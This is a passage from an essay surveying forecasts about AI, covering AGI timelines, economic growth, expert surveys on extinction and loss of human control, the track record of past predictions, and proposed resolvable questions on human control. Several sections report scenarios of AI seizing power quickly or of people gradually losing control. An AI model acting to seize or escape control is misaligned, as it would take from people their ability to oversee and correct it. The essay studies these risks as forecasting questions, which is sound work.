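The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower change. The institute regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as AI that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for no more than five times the cost.

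The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Because these dates assume that the panel will agree before 2100, someone who held all the median expert views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25).

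The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance of reaching a harder milestone than the panel's, more than a decade earlier. The panel answered before the famous proofs and METR's report, which may explain part of the gap. But its experts would have had to move their dates by decades to match the project's forecast.

In 2025 the average expert on the panel expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute's report first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after criticism. The two measures differ because if every expert expected exactly 23% of the panel to say so, they would all be predicting that most of the panel would say something else.

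### Economic growth

Economists expect much less of AI than the head of Anthropic does. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 academic economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy research, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with the usual forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

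Professional forecasters have since given a similar figure. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), they expected growth of 2.4% in 2029.

Amodei has suggested that sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year may be possible. Over ten years, an economy growing at 2.5% a year reaches 1.28 times its original size, compared with 2.6 times at 10% and more than six times at 20%. The typical employee of an AI company agreed with the economists, so some of the industry's leaders seem more optimistic than its staff.

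Faster progress in AI might not bring the two sides together. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, could accept every date in the AI Futures Project's update and still expect factories and hospitals to change slowly.

### The few forecasts about control

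The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, questioned 386 technology experts. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives and in society's main systems within ten years. A majority (56%) thought that once AI was significantly more advanced, it would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions, and another 24% thought it would do so for nearly half. In their written answers, the experts worried most about the loss of human agency.

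"Influence, guide or control" covers very different things. It includes a driver glancing at a suggested route, who has lost nothing, and a loan applicant rejected by a bank's software, who may have no way to object.

The experts also chose whether to answer the center's invitation, so they were not a random sample. People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend an hour writing about it. The figures describe these 386 people and have no meaningful margin of error as estimates of what experts in general think.

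For a similar canvassing, *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), the center's predecessor and the Pew Research Center asked 540 experts whether, by 2035, designers would make AI systems that let people easily control most decisions that involve technology. Of these experts, 56% said no and 44% said yes. The 2026 survey also produced a 56% figure, but the two surveys can't show whether experts have become more worried, because the earlier question was about design, the later one was about how widely AI would be involved, and different people answered.

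AI Impacts, a research group, asked about losing control more directly in its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5%, and that the mean was 16.2% because some researchers gave much higher figures. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

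The choice of respondents can matter a lot. Before the public event in that title, held at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience an adapted version of the question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The wording had changed slightly and more than two years had passed since the researchers' survey, but people who go to an event about AI risk are also likely to be unusually worried about it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the wording of a question can strongly affect the forecasts people give. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should have been no later than the first.

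The question about disempowerment doesn't mention speed or cause, so the answers don't distinguish a sudden loss of control from a gradual one. Three researchers could all answer 5%, one thinking of an engineered plague, another of an AI system that seizes power in a week, and the third of a century in which people slowly lose their say over everything. They would want governments to do different things. A fourth might expect people to end up rich and powerless, but answer 0% because that doesn't seem "severe". AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists a newer edition of the survey, from 2024, but that was still before AI had proved any of the famous conjectures.

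The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The definition is clear, but it excludes the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe unless people starve on that scale. It also excludes the long, comfortable period in luxury apartments that Duvenaud describes.

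Some recent forecasts concern only a sudden loss of control. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who had described the "slow-rolling catastrophe" in 2019, said in November that AI might take over within six to twelve months. In September DiMolfetta (2026) reported for Nextgov/FCW on a survey in which dozens of serving and retired officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10% or higher. Nearly half the respondents worked or had worked for the US Defense Department. The survey question was about whether people can restrain AI systems, and they might manage that but still lose their influence over the institutions that use them.

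Foreign policy experts have come closer to describing a gradual loss of control. In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 of them about the world in 2035. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep pace with AI and that AI companies were already gaining power relative to the public sector. If people still ran those companies, this would be a concentration of power among people rather than a loss of control to machines.

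### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies expected progress slightly too soon. What they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen.

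Forecasts about mathematics had the biggest errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous unsolved problem. In 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). AI solved one of these problems in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

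Todd made similar mistakes himself. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He had thought of a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, but AI progress tends to follow a scale on which that is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%.

AI revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on national output or employment by now.

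*AI 2027* mostly erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. That is a good record for such a bold forecast, although at the revised pace a year of the scenario's progress would have taken about 16 months.

Forecasters' skill at predicting what AI can do may not carry over to questions of control. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) correctly anticipated chatbots that make notes to themselves and then turn into agents. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up, but most of his predictions about politics and culture did not. Forecasters could extend a graph of computing power, but they have no such graph for what a parliament will do. Whether people keep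 control depends largely on parliaments, companies and habits, so forecasts about it deserve less trust than forecasts about what AI can do.

### Older predictions

Some famous predictions about machines were far too early. In 1958 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years, or by 1985. Computers had begun to prove theorems and play games that people find hard, and he expected other work to follow. But work that people find easy, such as tidying a kitchen, turned out to be much harder for machines.

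Simon's economic forecast was better. He expected people to stay in work because employers would use them wherever they had a comparative advantage over machines, and people were still in work in 1985.

John Maynard Keynes was right about economic growth but overestimated how far working hours would fall. In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), he predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, and that people might work 15 hours a week. With four years left in the forecast period, income per person in Britain and the US has already risen more than fourfold, but full-time workers there still work well over twice his 15 hours. Many could have taken more of the gain as free time, but they or their employers preferred more income.

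Wassily Leontief, who compared workers to horses, made a more careful version of the same mistake. In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), he and Faye Duchin estimated that intensive automation would let the US produce the same goods in 2000 with over 20 million fewer workers than existing technology would require. That estimate may have been about right, but people wanted more goods and services, and American employment rose from about 100 million in the early 1980s to 137 million in 2000. Leontief gave no date for his broader warning that human labour would become unimportant, so nobody can say whether it was wrong or only early.

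Physicists have made the opposite mistake of expecting discovery to end. In 1894 Albert Michelson said that most of the great underlying principles of physics had probably been firmly established, and that future discoveries would lie in the sixth decimal place of measurements. Within eleven years physicists had found X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and had begun quantum theory and relativity. Michelson himself had helped carry out an 1887 experiment whose puzzling result relativity would explain. He saw few questions left because he considered only those physicists already knew how to ask. In 1980 Stephen Hawking suggested that physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the century, but they still don't have one.

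Some current forecasts may repeat these mistakes. Lifland and colleagues risk repeating Simon's if, as Tadepalli objects, they assume that AI which masters its own field will soon master all the others. Anyone who predicts mass unemployment from AI's abilities alone may be making Leontief's mistake, since people change what they buy and which jobs they do. The researchers who said 2054 made a different error, using slow progress in the past to predict a technology that was speeding up. Long experience of predictions like Simon's may have made them more cautious. The record therefore gives no general reason to move every date later or earlier, but it does suggest forecasting a technology's arrival separately from its effect on people.

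### Questions that could be settled

A useful forecast about control needs a date and a public source that everyone accepts in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute has come close with a question about whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, but the restriction didn't count because the company had already released them. Applying the question's wording this strictly makes the forecast possible to score.

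Three questions in the same style would bear directly on human control:

- If a G7 government tests its officials before 2032 by hiding known errors among at least 1,000 benefit decisions made by AI, and publishes the result, will the officials catch at least half of the errors?
- In any year before 2036, will personal income taxes and social security contributions make up less than 40% of tax revenue, on average, across the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries?
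- Before 2036, will any G20 country pass a law that lets an AI system own property in its own name?

The benefits question is about whether human review works, rather than whether it exists. If no government runs such a test, the forecast is void, so forecasters should also estimate how likely one is.

The tax question concerns the state's dependence on its citizens, which Kulveit and colleagues think protects those citizens. The two taxes brought in about half of OECD tax revenue in the early 2020s. A fall below 40% would be large but not always a bad sign, since a country might tax land or pollution more and wages less. Income tax also applies to investment income, so the share could stay the same while wages shrank. Forecasters would also need to look at labour's share of national income.

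A "yes" to the property question would be the clearest sign of the three, because a legislature would have given AI a power that only people and their organisations now have. We would learn less from a "no", since AI could control a great deal of property that people still owned on paper.
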